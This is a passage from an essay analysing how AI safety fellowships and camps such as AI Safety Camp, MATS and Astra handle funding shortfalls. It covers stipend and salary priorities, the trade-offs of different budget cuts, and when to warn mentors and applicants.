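| $300,000 | 40 | Stipends |

The camp cuts stipends first. A drop from $300,000 to $70,000 removes 77% of the budget but only five of the 40 projects. Losing another $30,000 removes ten more projects and an organiser. Below $40,000, the camp gives up the full edition and mainly tries to keep its two organisers from taking other jobs. It received $45,115 from Manifund and ran 27 projects, close to the number expected from its budget at that level, though it may have had other income.

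If the camp had money for only some stipends, project leads would get them first, at $1,500 each, then team members in low-income countries, at $1,000 each, then everyone else. The tenth edition had already followed roughly this order. The camp's full-size plan had budgeted $126,000 for salaries and $185,000 for stipends. It ended up spending 87% of the salary budget and 41% of the stipend budget.

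Paying organisers before participants makes sense for this program, despite the organisers' obvious conflict of interest. Team members put in about ten hours a week and can keep a job, while nobody can run the camp for months without an income. The ninth edition did the reverse only because its remaining money was earmarked. An organiser negotiating a grant should ask for permission to move money between stipends and salaries, since a restriction that seems harmless when funding is plentiful can later leave a program with paid participants and no staff.

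After the camp cut stipends, some people who wanted them didn't get them. The camp offers stipends only to those who say the money would help their work, and Ellen's estimates for the tenth edition imply that up to about 97 of the 156 team members said it would. Yet 90% of the people invited that year joined, compared with 78% of those accepted the year before, when the camp paid stipends more widely. Small stipends don't seem to decide whether people join a part-time program.

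### Does restarting cost more than continuing?

Ellen argued that donors should keep the camp running even in years when funding was scarce, because rebuilding it after the organisers had left would cost more. He gave no figure for the cost of restarting.

As a rough comparison, continuing is cheaper than stopping and restarting if K × T is less than p × R, where K is the yearly cost of keeping the organisers, T is the number of years until normal funding returns, p is the probability that anyone would want to restart the camp, and R is the cost of restarting. This leaves out the value of projects in the meantime. Under the lowest budget, including the leftover money, K is $36,000. If two new organisers would need six extra months to learn the job and rebuild contacts, R is $84,000 at the $7,000 per person per month that the camp used for planning.

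If a restart is certain, continuing is cheaper for a gap of up to about 2.3 years. If the chance of a restart is only 50%, the limit is about 1.2 years. So Ellen's claim is plausible for a short gap and doubtful for a long one. The ten projects supported each year would count in favour of continuing, while any better use of the organisers' time would count against it.

The camp's history is inconclusive. The first edition cost only €11,572, which suggests a small camp is cheap to start when six organisers share the work and the costs don't include their pay. Most of the organisers changed from one early edition to the next, but Ellen was involved in all of the first ten, once as an adviser, so nobody has had to rebuild the camp without help from someone who had run it. Linsefors left after the tenth because she was tired of organising, so secure funding doesn't guarantee experienced people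 will stay.

Astra returned after a gap of about two years. Constellation announced the first cohort, of around 20 people, for the winter of 2023-24. The next began on January 5, 2026, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. Constellation gives no reason for the gap, so it shouldn't count as an example of a funding cut.

The Astra Fellowship shows that a fellowship can keep some of its mentors through two years without a cohort. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research mentored in the first cohort and is on Constellation's later mentor list. So are Aryan Bhatt, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, who were fellows in the first cohort. Constellation had an advantage over AI Safety Camp because many of these people continued to meet at its office. The third cohort followed much sooner. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* gives its dates as September 2026 to February 2027.

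### Ways to save a quarter of the budget

Full-time, in-person fellowships have more to cut than AI Safety Camp, but each cut does more harm. Suppose an organiser planned 60 places at $40,800 each, the figure MATS quoted for 2026, and then lost a quarter of the money. The table uses MATS's Summer 2026 stipend and computing budget to show how large each cut would have to be to cover the loss on its own.

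| Change | Size of the cut needed | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer places | 60 down to 45 | Fifteen people miss out |
| Lower stipends | $15,000 down to $4,800 | People without savings can't come |
| Smaller computing budgets | $12,000 down to $1,800 | Some experiments become impossible |
| Shorter program | 12 weeks down to about 9 | Less finished research |
| Remote work | About three-quarters of housing, food, travel and other costs | Fellows pay their own rent and meet fewer people |

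**Offering fewer places** is the simplest choice, and the remaining fellows get the program they applied for. But since applications predict performance poorly, the fifteen people cut would probably have done nearly as well as the rest. The US National Science Foundation did this in April 2025, when it offered 1,000 graduate research fellowships, about half as many as the year before. That June it offered about 500 more to people who had missed out, but most American graduate schools' mid-April deadline for replying to offers had already passed.

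Cutting every fellow's stipend by a quarter, from $15,000 to $11,250, would save only four places, letting the organiser keep 49 instead of 45. MATS's 2023 stipend cut made room for many more, probably because its stipends came from a separate grant.

In an older MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have joined without a stipend. The share of applicants who would join unpaid is probably lower. Alumni accepted the stipend, could move for the program and mostly liked it, and many have since found well-paid jobs that make a few unpaid months seem worthwhile. The sample also excludes anyone who turned down a place or never applied because of money. Even if the 30% figure held for applicants, only 57 of the 189 whom mentors ranked for Summer 2026 would join, too few to fill 60 unpaid places.

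Shortening the program from twelve weeks to ten, the length of MATS's autumn 2026 cohort, would save at most 17%, because flights and visas cost the same for a shorter stay. Fellows would also have less time for research, and many already need an extension to finish, so the cost may just move to the next grant.

The best evidence on running a fellowship remotely comes from AI Safety Camp. Participants rated its first three editions, all in person, 4.7 out of 5 on average. The average for the five online editions with ratings was 4.0, but the wording of the question changed at the same time, so the true difference may be smaller. Online participants also became less likely to say they would ask someone outside their own team for help, with the average falling from 3.3 to 2.5 between the fourth and ninth editions. A remote fellowship can still produce research, but it offers much less to a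 newcomer who needs contacts in the field.

Postponing a cohort saves little, because staff still need to be paid. If five staff cost $10,000 a month each, a four-month delay costs $200,000, about as much as five places. Postponing makes sense only if the organiser expects the late grant to pay for clearly more than that, and if the mentors and best candidates can wait.

I expect an in-person fellowship would do the least harm by offering somewhat fewer places, matching computing budgets to each project's needs, and keeping stipends high enough to live on. A part-time online program can cut stipends first, except for people who couldn't take part without them.

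### What to tell mentors and applicants, and when

The best time to announce a possible cut depends on when applications to other programs close. For cohorts starting in January 2027, MATS closed applications on September 6, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge on September 13, and LASR Labs, a London program in which small teams write a paper, on September 20, according to cleverhack. An organiser who cancelled a January cohort in October would have left applicants unable to apply to any of these. AI Safety Camp was still open until November 29, but it is part-time and offers little or no pay.

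Mentors need to know earlier, before they design projects. AI Safety Camp takes proposals from project leads in September, helps improve them in October, and opens team applications in November. Cancelling in August would waste almost nobody's time, but by December leads would already have written plans and interviewed applicants.

Linsefors's announcement in April 2024 is a good model for what to say. She was very sure the tenth edition would happen because the salary money was already in the bank, and she offered to bet on it at ten to one. She said the stipend fund was almost empty and people in low- and middle-income countries would get stipends first if it was refilled. Project leads could start planning, and participants who needed a stipend knew not to count on one. That December, a month before the start, the camp was still asking donors to fund stipends.

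For each promise, an organiser can likewise say whether the money is in the account, approved by a funder or only hoped for. Even a commitment can fail if the funder collapses, as the seventh edition's unpaid stipends show, so the organiser should also tell fellows who are about to resign from a job what they would do in that case. If the organiser cancels the cohort for lack of money, they should give mentors and applicants that reason on the same day.
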